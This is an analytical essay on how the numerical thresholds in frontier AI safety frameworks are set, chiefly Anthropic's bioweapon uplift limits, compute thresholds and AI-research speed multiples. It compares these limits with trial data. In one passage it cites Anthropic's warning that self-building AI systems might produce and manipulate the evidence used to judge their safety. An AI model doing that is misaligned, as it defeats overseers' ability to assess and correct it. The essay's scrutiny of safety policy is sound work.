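# Whether the numerical thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks are derived from models of harm

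## What a threshold is and what deriving one would require

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards each result requires. Most frameworks cover AI systems that help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or automate AI research. The American developers Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models.

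*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy institute GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that have since drawn on these policies. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use. The EU's Code of Practice, which accompanies the AI Act, commits signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

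A threshold is the point at which a finding about a model creates a duty for its developer. Some thresholds are stated only in words, while others include a number, such as a multiple, a test score or an amount of computation. A number that is too high can let a dangerous model reach the public before its safeguards exist, and one that is too low can make the developer spend money and withhold a useful product with no gain in safety. Whether the number is right depends on how someone chose it, particularly whether they derived it from an estimate of harm.

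### The if-then rule

Every framework with thresholds has a conditional rule at its core: if a model reaches a stated level, the developer applies stated safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that such a rule is attractive because it suits risks that have not yet appeared. A developer neither pays for safeguards years before it needs them nor starts on them too late.

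Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It describes two levels in each area. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused the work on Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the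 model had met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. In November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and released it only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

A *rule-out* is a result low enough to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold, and a *rule-in* is a result high enough to conclude that it has. Results often fall between the two, as Astra's did between August and September, and most frameworks have to deal with such cases. A rule-out number must be low enough to avoid missing dangers, while a rule-in number must be high enough to avoid false alarms, so an argument that justifies one does not necessarily justify the other.

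OpenAI's definition of the Critical cyber level uses no numbers and describes a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them with little or no human guidance. Microsoft also chose qualitative thresholds, to stay flexible while understanding of these risks is still developing. Numbers tend to appear in the tests that show whether a model has reached a level and in the size of the harm that counts as catastrophic, and occasionally in the wording of the level itself.

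Anthropic, one of the companies that started the rule, has loosened its "then" half. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, and it says in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally. It does promise to delay development where needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. These changes matter for deriving a threshold because the right height depends on what happens when a model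 crosses it, so a number that makes sense for triggering a pause may be far too high for triggering a closer look.

### Four kinds of threshold

The standard typology comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a short brief of February that year.

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which duties or tests apply. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The EU AI Act, for example, sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Compute is easy to measure and understand, and so far models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less compute. A fixed threshold therefore misses small models with dangerous skills and includes large harmless ones, and the Forum recommends it at best as a first filter. Some developers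 use *effective compute*, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. In Anthropic's example, using three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient increases effective compute ninefold. This measure is less simple because someone has to estimate the gain from algorithms.

A *risk threshold* is a stated limit on the acceptable probability and severity of harm. Aviation regulators use one when they cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Risk thresholds are linked more directly than any other kind to what society cares about. The Forum objects to them on practical grounds. Aviation has long records and well-understood ways of failing, while frontier AI has little history, may fail in unprecedented ways, and causes harm through interactions with people and institutions that nobody can model well. Someone also has to decide how much risk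 is acceptable, and the Forum wants that discussion to include parties other than the developers.

Most frameworks use *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Capability thresholds are more directly related to the hazard than compute thresholds are, and developers can test for a capability more easily than they can estimate a risk. But the damage a capability does also depends on who gets access to it and how they use it, which the threshold doesn't capture. To test for a capability, a developer may use a *benchmark cut-off*, a score on a fixed test that it treats as a sign that the model is near or past the threshold.

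*Outcome-based thresholds* start from the outcomes to be avoided. Meta names outcomes it considers intolerable, writes scenarios that would lead to them, and assesses whether its model would uniquely enable any of those scenarios. One such outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. In one scenario for this outcome, small groups of such people consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. The Forum values this approach because the scenarios stay useful as models change, and it lists no weakness. However, the "uniquely" condition is a weakness, because if two companies release equally capable models, neither model uniquely enables anything.

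The Forum settles on capability thresholds as an "effective compromise" between risk and compute thresholds. This is reasonable as an argument about measurement, but a developer cannot use it to determine how much of a capability is too much. The Forum, whose members apply these thresholds to themselves, proposed no figure in the brief.

### The five links of a derivation

To get from a notion of unacceptable harm to a number on a test takes five things: a tolerated level of harm, the scenarios that could cause harm, the probability of each scenario without AI, the change that a model makes to that probability, and the test score that signals this change. In symbols, a model adds an expected yearly harm of

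Σ pᵢ × (mᵢ − 1) × Hᵢ

where Hᵢ is the harm that scenario i would do, pᵢ is its yearly probability without AI, and mᵢ is the factor by which the model multiplies that probability. (A model could also make an attack deadlier, in which case Hᵢ rises as well.) The threshold is the test score at which this sum reaches the tolerated level.

An example with invented figures shows how a threshold could be derived. Without AI, a scenario that would kill 1,000 people, about the level at which the UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic, has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. The expected toll is one death a year. If society tolerates four more, an AI model may multiply the probability by at most five. If the starting chance is instead five in 1,000, the expected toll without AI is five deaths a year, and the permitted multiplier drops to 1.8. A fivefold limit can therefore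 be derived, but it holds only for its particular inputs, and a modest disagreement about one of them changes it a lot.

How much harm to tolerate is a value judgement that experiments cannot settle. Precedent from other hazardous industries and public deliberation can inform it, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers cannot make it alone. Many frameworks and laws contain a *harm floor*, the smallest harm that counts as catastrophic, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money. The calculation also needs the frequency or probability at which society would tolerate such an event, which a floor of 1,000 deaths does not specify.

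Developers take the scenarios from *threat models*, which describe who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI system would help. Analysts either start from a catastrophe and look for ways AI might cause it, or start from what models can do and look for misuses. Good practice combines the two. The evidence comes from expert consultation, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies. The sum omits any scenario that nobody thought of, however likely it is. Google DeepMind derives its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. This ties the choice of capability to harm, but it yields no quantity until someone assigns probabilities and severities to the paths, which turns the threat model into a *risk model*.

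The probability of an attack without AI is hard to estimate because attacks on this scale hardly ever happen. Nuclear engineers can count how often a component has failed, but the Forum notes that when AI developers have numbers at all, they often come from experts' estimates. Developers also disagree about what "without AI" means. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021 when it assesses help to novices with biological and chemical threats, and Anthropic uses a 2023 baseline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare with whatever else is available now. A fixed date gives a stable standard, but a developer may struggle to keep to it if its competitors do not. A moving baseline can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". If each of five successive models raises the probability of an attack by 20% over what existing tools allow, and the limit for any one model is 25%, all five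 pass, but the probability ends up at about two and a half times where it started.

A model's *uplift* is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Researchers can express it as a ratio or as a difference. The choice matters because a rise in the success rate from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% are both fivefold, but the first adds four percentage points and the second adds forty. The best evidence would be controlled trials comparing a group that has the model with a similar group that does not, along with some estimate of how many people would attempt the task. Google DeepMind words one of its weapons thresholds almost as a risk calculation, but does not give values for the quantities. A model crosses the threshold if it gives low- to medium-resourced actors an uplift that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a baseline without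 generative AI.

Finally, deriving a threshold requires evidence that a given test score corresponds to a given uplift in the real world. This would mean evaluating several models both on the test and in realistic trials, to see whether higher scores go with greater uplift. The two may not rise in proportion. If an attack needs three independent steps to succeed and a model doubles the success rate at each from 20% to 40%, the chance of completing all three rises eightfold. But if the model improves only the written plan, and most people fail at the laboratory work, even a large gain on a planning test may barely change the outcome. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed its thresholds.

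### Four grades

The published record on any number falls into one of four grades:

1. **Derivation published.** The developer or legislator has set out the inputs and the calculation, and an outsider could rework the number from them.
2. **Derivation claimed but unpublished.** The developer attributes the number to a risk model or threat model that outsiders cannot inspect.
3. **Anchored to a reference point.** The number comes from something outside the risk calculation, such as an expert's score or the size of the largest existing model.
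4. **No reason given.**

Numbers in the last two grades are *conventions*, meaning they were set by judgement or by a convenient reference point, with no published calculation from harm. Where a developer has published part of the chain, the grade depends on the step that produced the number. For instance, a threat model can justify testing for help with pathogens without justifying a threshold of five rather than three.

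The grades describe how a threshold was set, not how good it is. A threshold derived from poor inputs can be worse than one based on a sensible anchor. A low grade also does not prove that no calculation exists, because developers have reasons to keep some of this work private. Anthropic, for example, gives the danger of helping attackers as one reason for redacting its Risk Reports, which assess its models.

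These are the main numbers in use:

| Number | Developer or law | Date | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold uplift in a bioweapons planning trial | Anthropic | 2025 | Stronger safeguards against weapons misuse |
| Double the rate of AI progress, plausibly because of automated research | Anthropic | July 2026 version | The automated-research threshold, which brings outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports |
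| AI able to replace all the company's researchers at a cost within a factor of 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 version | The same threshold, by a separate route |
| Scores on fixed benchmarks | Magic, xAI | In use by December 2025 | The developer's assessment of a model's risk |
| 10^25 FLOP of training compute | EU AI Act | 2024 | A presumption of systemic risk, with added duties |
| 10^26 FLOP of training compute | California SB 53 | 2025 | Coverage by the law; large developers must publish a framework |
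| Harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Anthropic | July 2026 version | Inclusion of a weapon under the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

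## The fivefold uplift figure and other uplift multipliers

In May 2025 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Opus 4, stronger protection against weapons misuse than any of its earlier models had. It based this decision partly on a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, published with the models to describe how they were tested, gives the trial's results and the limits the company judged them by. By those limits, uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk, and uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable.

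Few developers have published anything this specific. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers in July 2025 and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that none of the biological tests from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta had a clear risk threshold of its own. The criticisms below are possible partly because Anthropic published its numbers.

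### How the trial worked

Anthropic's policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added real-time filters that block dangerous exchanges and tighter security against model theft. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

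In the trial, groups of 8 to 10 participants, hired through two contractors, had up to two days to draft a comprehensive acquisition plan. The control group had only the internet. The other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric, which neither company has published.

The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. The Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable than the released one.

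Every participant's plan contained critical failures. The scores therefore measure partial credit, and a score of 63% doesn't mean a plan has a 63% chance of working. If Anthropic had counted only plans free of critical failures, every group would have scored zero and it could not have calculated a ratio. The ratio of rubric scores can still be informative, since people who get more of the steps right are presumably closer to success. But a derivation from harm requires a different quantity, the factor by which a model multiplies the probability of an attack.

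Opus 4's result was below the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic considered it close enough that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. It therefore applied ASL-3, calling the decision precautionary and provisional. Other tests also supported the decision. For example, Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model for three days and noted substantially increased risk in parts of the acquisition process. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

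### Five times 25%

If the highest possible score is 100%, no model could have reached the fivefold limit, because five times the control group's 25% is 125%. The 2.8 limit corresponds to a score of 70%, which was attainable, so only that limit could have made a difference. Ho and Berg raised this problem a few weeks after the system card came out. They allowed that 125% could make sense if the rubric permits scores above 100%, but Anthropic had not given the range of possible scores.

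Anthropic also offered an alternative to the fivefold limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. There are at least three ways to read it:

| Meaning of a raw uplift of 0.8 | Score needed when the control group scores 25% | Control score at which it equals fivefold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| The assisted group scores 80% | 80%, or 3.2 times the control score | 16% |
| The assisted group scores 80 percentage points more than the control group | 105% | 20% |
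| The gain makes up 80% of the assisted group's score | 125% | Any |

Ho and Berg suggest that Anthropic may have used the last of these definitions, although they find a simple difference in scores more natural. On that reading, 0.8 is the fivefold limit written another way and has the same problem. The first reading has some precedent in the system card for the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic said there that it had registered in advance that an average score of 80% in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, while scores below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong.

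If 0.8 means a score of 80%, the raw limit and the fivefold limit are equivalent only when the control group scores 16%. With a control score of 25%, a model would reach the raw limit at 3.2 times the control score and could never reach the fivefold limit. The old thresholds of 50% and 80% fit Anthropic's decisions better than the multipliers do. Opus 4's 63% falls between them, where the evidence is unclear, and Sonnet 4's 42% falls below both.

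The ratio also depends heavily on how well the control group does. If the control group had scored 20%, the Opus 4 group's 63% would have given a ratio of 3.15, above the 2.8 limit. If it had scored 30%, the ratio would have been 2.1, with no change in the quality of the assisted group's plans. With about ten people in a group, one or two unusually able or unlucky participants could shift the group's score by five points.

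### How uncertain the ratio is

Anthropic does not define the ± in its description of the trial. It could be the standard deviation of individual scores, the standard error of the average, or half the width of a 95% confidence interval for the average. These give very different ranges for the uplift. The figures below are rough 95% intervals calculated from the published scores, assuming that each group had eight people, the groups were independent, and the logarithm of the ratio is roughly normally distributed.

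| Meaning of the ± | Opus 4 (2.53 times) | Sonnet 4 (1.70 times) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.7 to 3.7 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Half of a 95% confidence interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The standard error is the least likely of the three. It would mean that individual control-group scores had a standard deviation of about 37 points around an average of 25%, with most people scoring near zero and a few scoring very high.

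Opus 4's interval contains 2.8 under every reading of the ±, so Anthropic was right to say that the trial could not rule out ASL-3. If the ± is a standard deviation, Sonnet 4's whole interval is below 2.8, and a formal statistical rule would have led to the same decision that Anthropic made. If it is half the width of a confidence interval, the trial could not rule out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 either, and Anthropic's decision must have rested on its other tests.

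A more cautious developer with small groups could require the top of the interval, not just the average, to be below the rule-out limit. On the standard-deviation reading, a model's measured uplift could then be no more than about 1.9. Anthropic in effect applied a margin when it treated 2.53 as too close. But it didn't say how large the margin was, so an outsider could not have predicted from the published limits how it would treat a model at 2.2.

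The choice of rubric adds uncertainty that these intervals do not include. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After Deloitte updated the rubric, the figure for the same model fell to 1.53, roughly halving the gain over the control group, but the limits of 2.8 and 5 did not change. If Anthropic had calibrated the limits to scores under the old rubric, they needed recalibrating for the new one. If it had set them without reference to any rubric, it would need another basis for comparing them with the scores.

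### Where the limits came from

Anthropic attributes the limits to "threat analysis" and gives its fullest account in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card from early 2025. It wrote that a fivefold uplift "in a 'real-world' uplift trial" would result in significant additional risk, and that an uplift of 2.8 times would keep the risk to an acceptable level. It then adopted "a similar uplift threshold" for its written trials, a choice it considered conservative, while acknowledging that these trials were much weaker proxies for real-world uplift. In the two trials the card describes, participants from a contractor scored 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees scored 27% and 57%.

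This history explains the 125% problem. In a realistic trial, most novices without help would fail, so success could rise fivefold, for example from 2% to 10%. The figure stops making sense only when Anthropic applies it to a test on which the control group already scores 25%, because five times that score is 125%. The system card for Opus 4 repeats the limits and the caveat about proxies but no longer mentions that the analysis concerned a real-world trial.

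Whether the move was conservative depends on how gains on written plans relate to gains in practice. Anthropic appears to reason that a model helps more with writing than with laboratory work, so a gain of 2.8 times on paper would mean a smaller gain in practice, and a model would reach a limit meant for real-world gains early. That is plausible, and the laboratory evidence so far supports it. However, this trial could not show more than a fourfold gain, even for a model that raised the real chance of success tenfold, from 1% to 10%. The same limit could therefore be cautious for a model that mostly improves people's writing but lax for one that solves the hardest practical problems.

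Anthropic also says it is unsure how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. This model would provide one step of a derivation, from the test score to the change in probability. Anthropic does not say that the model also produced the limits, and it has not published the model's structure or inputs. But the precision of the 2.8 figure suggests that it was calculated, since someone choosing a number by intuition would be more likely to pick three.

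Ho and Berg complain that readers cannot tell where the limits came from. They accept that secrecy about the rubric may be partly justified, because details of a test could reveal which steps are hard and how a model helps with them. But they doubt this explains everything, since Anthropic also left out details that seem harmless, such as the range of possible scores. Anthropic says that it withholds some thresholds and results because they are sensitive, but that it shares its complete assessment with the outside partners who test its models. Those partners may therefore have seen more of the reasoning than the public has.

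The objection about secrecy is strong for some inputs and weak for others. Estimates of how often novices fail at each step could show an attacker where to seek help. The yearly harm that Anthropic is prepared to tolerate and the total probability of an attack without AI would not show this, and readers need those two figures most. If a model multiplies the yearly probability of a successful attack by 2.8, it adds 1.8 times the harm expected without it. That could be a small number of deaths or a very large one, depending on the baseline, which Anthropic has not published.

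The multiplier also leaves out the number of people who attempt an attack. If a model raised each attacker's chance of success 2.53 times and also led twice as many people to try, the number of successful attacks would rise about fivefold. A trial with assigned participants cannot measure how many more people would try.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025), which argues that the company's new protections are adequate, is hard to reconcile with numerical limits. It says that the risk of AI helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics", and that nobody can yet make confident quantitative statements about the resulting risk of catastrophic harm or the expected damage. Anthropic therefore adopts a largely qualitative standard, which is to find the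 most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them.

The two documents do not strictly contradict each other. A probabilistic model can use experts' judgements where statistics are missing, and the safeguards report concerns how robust the protections must be, not when they are needed. But if Anthropic cannot state expected harm with confidence, its claim that an uplift of 2.8 times keeps risk "at acceptable levels" rests at best on rough estimates that it was willing to use for deciding when protections are needed but not for deciding how robust to make them.

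The safeguards report and the trial also consider different timescales. The safeguards report concentrates on attackers who need weeks or months of guidance and dozens of queries. Its main analysis provisionally excludes the case where a novice quickly gets a good plan from the model and then works without it. The trial came closest to measuring that excluded case, because it gave people at most two days and graded the plan.

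In a footnote, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) describes the magnitude of the risk, and even the company's ability to estimate it meaningfully, as "a source of healthy debate within Anthropic".

On the published record, the limits of 5 and 2.8 belong in the grade "derivation claimed but unpublished". The raw figure of 0.8 ranks lower. If it comes from the 80% mark, it is probably a convention, because Anthropic used 80% marks in two other biological tests in the same system card, although those tests measure different things. None of this means that the decision about Opus 4 was wrong. Despite their criticism, Ho and Berg conclude that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests showed that the danger was plausible and could not rule it out.

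### From written plans to laboratory work

A text-based trial leaves out most of what makes a biological weapon hard to produce. Participants don't have to obtain materials, sustain the work for months, or acquire tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. Experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters.

Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in 2024 with basic biology protocols. It reports that participants with Claude did no better than those with only the internet. But the trial had only eight participants, and all of them did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be a smaller barrier than many people think. The tasks were easy, though, and a trial can show little uplift when the control group nearly always succeeds.

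Hong and colleagues reported much better evidence in February 2026, from a laboratory trial with 153 novices. Four of the 77 novices with access to AI models (5.2%) completed the whole set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is about 0.8, so the models appear to have given no help, but nine successes are too few to measure the ratio well. The same rough method as before gives an interval from 0.2 to 2.8. A fivefold gain in completing the whole set looks very unlikely for these models, but a doubling remains possible.

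The researchers also estimated the effect on a typical individual task, where they had more successes, at about 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not specified this analysis before seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

This trial is closer than Anthropic's to the "real-world" trial for which Anthropic first stated its limits. Its per-task estimate of 1.4 is well below the 2.53 that Opus 4 achieved on written plans in the same year, and even the top of its interval is below 2.8. The two trials used different tasks, participants and models, so the difference between 2.53 and 1.4 cannot be used as a conversion rate, but it does suggest that much of a gain on written plans can disappear in the laboratory.

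However, Anthropic's limits apply to total uplift, and small gains on single tasks can compound. A gain of 1.4 times on each of three independent tasks becomes 2.7 times for all three, and over five tasks it becomes 5.4 times, which would exceed Anthropic's upper limit. The completion figures show no sign of compounding, but they are too sparse to rule out a moderate amount. A developer who wanted to derive a limit from laboratory data would have to decide which of these quantities to limit.

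The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and several stronger generations have followed. Uplift on written plans has already changed over a similar period. Anthropic notes that a 2023 experiment designed much like its own found no statistically significant difference between plans written with AI models and plans written with the internet alone. A laboratory result from one generation of models may go out of date just as fast.

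### What happened to the multiplier after Opus 4

By Ho and Berg's count, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) described two or three biological evaluations in several paragraphs, and the card for Opus 4, about 15 months later, described ten in more than ten pages. By November 2025, the testing had changed direction. The uplift trial listed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 was a virology exercise aimed at the next level, ASL-4, which concerned help to much more capable groups.

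Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, still includes the acquisition trial in a summary table. The entry for Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, gives the scores from Opus 4 because Anthropic had not repeated the trial. The table lists "ASL-3 threshold: 2.8× uplift" beside these scores and omits the fivefold figure. In 2025, a result of 2.8 or below had been grounds for ruling out ASL-3, and results between 2.8 and 5 had no label. The table presents 2.8 as the threshold, which makes the stated rule stricter.

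In practice, Anthropic had stopped using the multiplier to decide which safeguards its strongest models needed. Since the launch of Opus 4, it has required ASL-3 safeguards for any model with similar or greater general capabilities, which it judges by scores on automated tests. It reserves uplift trials, which are more expensive, for models below the frontier, where the necessary safeguards are less obvious.

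The working threshold therefore became "about as capable as Opus 4", a model that scored below the 2.8 threshold in Anthropic's own table. This practice is cautious, since it extends a precautionary decision to every later model of similar strength. It also means Anthropic does not need to know whether 2.8 was the right number. But it cannot show that the threshold is set correctly, because Anthropic never determined that Opus 4 had crossed it.

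Later decisions also relied on comparisons with earlier models. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident whether any model passes the threshold for help with known weapons. It treated Opus 5 as having passed because the model was broadly more capable than earlier models it had already treated as passing, such as Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections as Opus 5 and treated it as having the same capabilities.

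Anthropic defends this looseness by arguing that exactly when a model crosses the threshold matters less if the necessary safeguards are already in place. This is reasonable for a company that protects all its strongest models in the same way. It is less helpful for cheaper models near the threshold, which are released with weaker protection if the company decides that ASL-3 is unnecessary. The company still needs some limit for those models, and 2.8 is the one it has published.

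### Thresholds stated in words

Anthropic's current policy contains no uplift multiplier for weapons. It uses words to define two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This is close to the old ASL-3 definition without the radiological and nuclear part.

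A model reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. The test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic still gives some quantities in the notes, where its example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, and its example of a small number of specialists is hundreds. These figures describe the people in the scenario and cannot be used to calculate a tolerated risk.

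Thresholds stated in words avoid the false precision of a fivefold limit that no score can reach. They also let assessors combine evidence that has no common scale, such as experts' opinions and test results. But with a word like "significantly", someone still has to decide how much help is too much, just as with a number, and outsiders will find it harder to see when the answer changes.

Anthropic's revision of CB-2 in May 2026 illustrates the difficulty. The threshold had previously covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors with novel weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers models that can substitute for scarce expertise. Anthropic called the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the revision. Two weeks later,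 in June, Anthropic judged that its new model Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but said that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That judgment would have been hard to explain under the earlier wording.

The new wording, a test of substitution, gives assessors something definite to look for, whereas "significantly help" is so broad that a good search engine might satisfy it. But the new test covers fewer routes to harm. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path. For instance, a model could make ten existing specialists much faster without replacing any of them. He also expects developers to change a threshold when a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. If he is right, the company fits the wording to its overall judgement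 of risk, and the wording does not constrain that judgement.

Anthropic now relies heavily on comparison between models for CB-2 as well. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic nevertheless concluded from additional evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this field, and that Opus 5 therefore had not crossed CB-2 either. This inference depends on the judgement that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, which Anthropic acknowledged was much less clear than a simple pass. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons as "limited" and noted its uncertainty, but did not give a ratio, as it would have in 2025.

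### Uplift in other developers' frameworks

Other developers mostly express uplift in words too. Ho and Berg consider the lower biological thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to be much alike, since each describes a model that meaningfully helps people with few resources and a moderate scientific background. Without numbers, readers cannot tell whether the three companies would require the same amount of uplift. They also cannot check by comparing test results, because developers rarely run each other's private tests. For example, Ho and Berg note that nobody knows how OpenAI's o4-mini, a model about as capable as Opus 4, would perform in Anthropic's acquisition trial.

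The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework did use a multiplier for cyberattacks. It set one threshold at assistance that reduces the overall cost of a high-impact attack by an order of magnitude or more, to a tenth or less. A limit on cost has an advantage over a limit on test scores, because cost has no ceiling of 100% and an economist can connect it to behaviour. Attacks at a tenth of the cost could become ten times as frequent if attackers have fixed budgets and only money holds them back, but the same saving might change very little if they lack skilled people or fear arrest. An order of magnitude is also a natural unit for rough estimates, so it is a likely choice for someone who wants to express a large change as a number.

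The company's weapons threshold would not need a separate limit on uplift because it is worded in terms of additional expected harm. A small multiplier on a likely attack could cross the threshold, while a large multiplier on a nearly impossible attack might not.

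## Multiples for the speed of AI research

Developers set thresholds for a model's ability to speed up AI research because new capabilities might arrive faster than people can test them and build safeguards, even if the model itself hurts no one directly. Anthropic added such a threshold to its policy in October 2024, explaining that this ability could bring rapid, unpredictable advances that outpace the company's ability to evaluate and address new risks. In its current policy, Anthropic adds that fast progress in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons could threaten international security or upset the balance of power.

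A threshold for the speed of AI research is difficult to derive from a model of harm. Faster research makes other scenarios more likely sooner, and it may lengthen the time during which a dangerous model lacks adequate safeguards, but it has no separate probability or death toll of its own. To derive a threshold, a developer would need to know how much faster capabilities can grow before safeguards fall behind, and how much expected harm each month of delay in safeguards adds. No developer appears to have published either figure.

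AI systems that fully build their own successors could be dangerous even if research continued at its ordinary pace. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* links such systems to a greater risk of humans losing control. The company also warns in its policy that these systems might produce much of the evidence used to judge their safety, and might manipulate it.

### The multiples on a common scale

Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. Double the rate means two years of ordinary progress in one year. Because progress compounds, this squares the yearly growth factor. In Anthropic's example, effective compute ordinarily grows ninefold a year, with equal contributions from compute and algorithms, so at double the rate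 it would grow 81-fold.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy gave a much larger figure for the same doubling. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, by multiplying yearly gains of 4.2 times from more training compute, 2.8 times from better algorithms, and 3 times from improvements made after the main training run. Doubling that pace would fit two years of growth into one, which is 35 squared, or 1,225. Anthropic rounded this to about 1,000.

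The policy describes the last of those three factors as an "informal estimate". With a value of 2, the threshold would be about 550-fold growth in a year, and with a value of 5 it would be about 3,500-fold. The baseline matters just as much. Growth of 81-fold in a year is double the pace in the current example but only 24% faster than the 2025 baseline.

OpenAI uses a multiple of five, and Google DeepMind uses about two. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, one sign of the Critical level in AI self-improvement is producing a new generation of models in one fifth of the time it took in 2024.

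| Developer and date | What counts as crossing | Baseline | Multiple | Time for a year of baseline progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Two years of progress in one, observed or projected | Average for early 2018 to early 2024 | 2 | 6 months |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of progress into one | 2018 to 2024 | 2 | 6 months |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Double the rate of progress, plausibly because of automation | The rate expected without significant help from AI | 2 | 6 months |
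| Anthropic, July 2026 | The same | The rate expected without significant help from AI, and also the fastest extended rate observed without it | 2 | 6 months |
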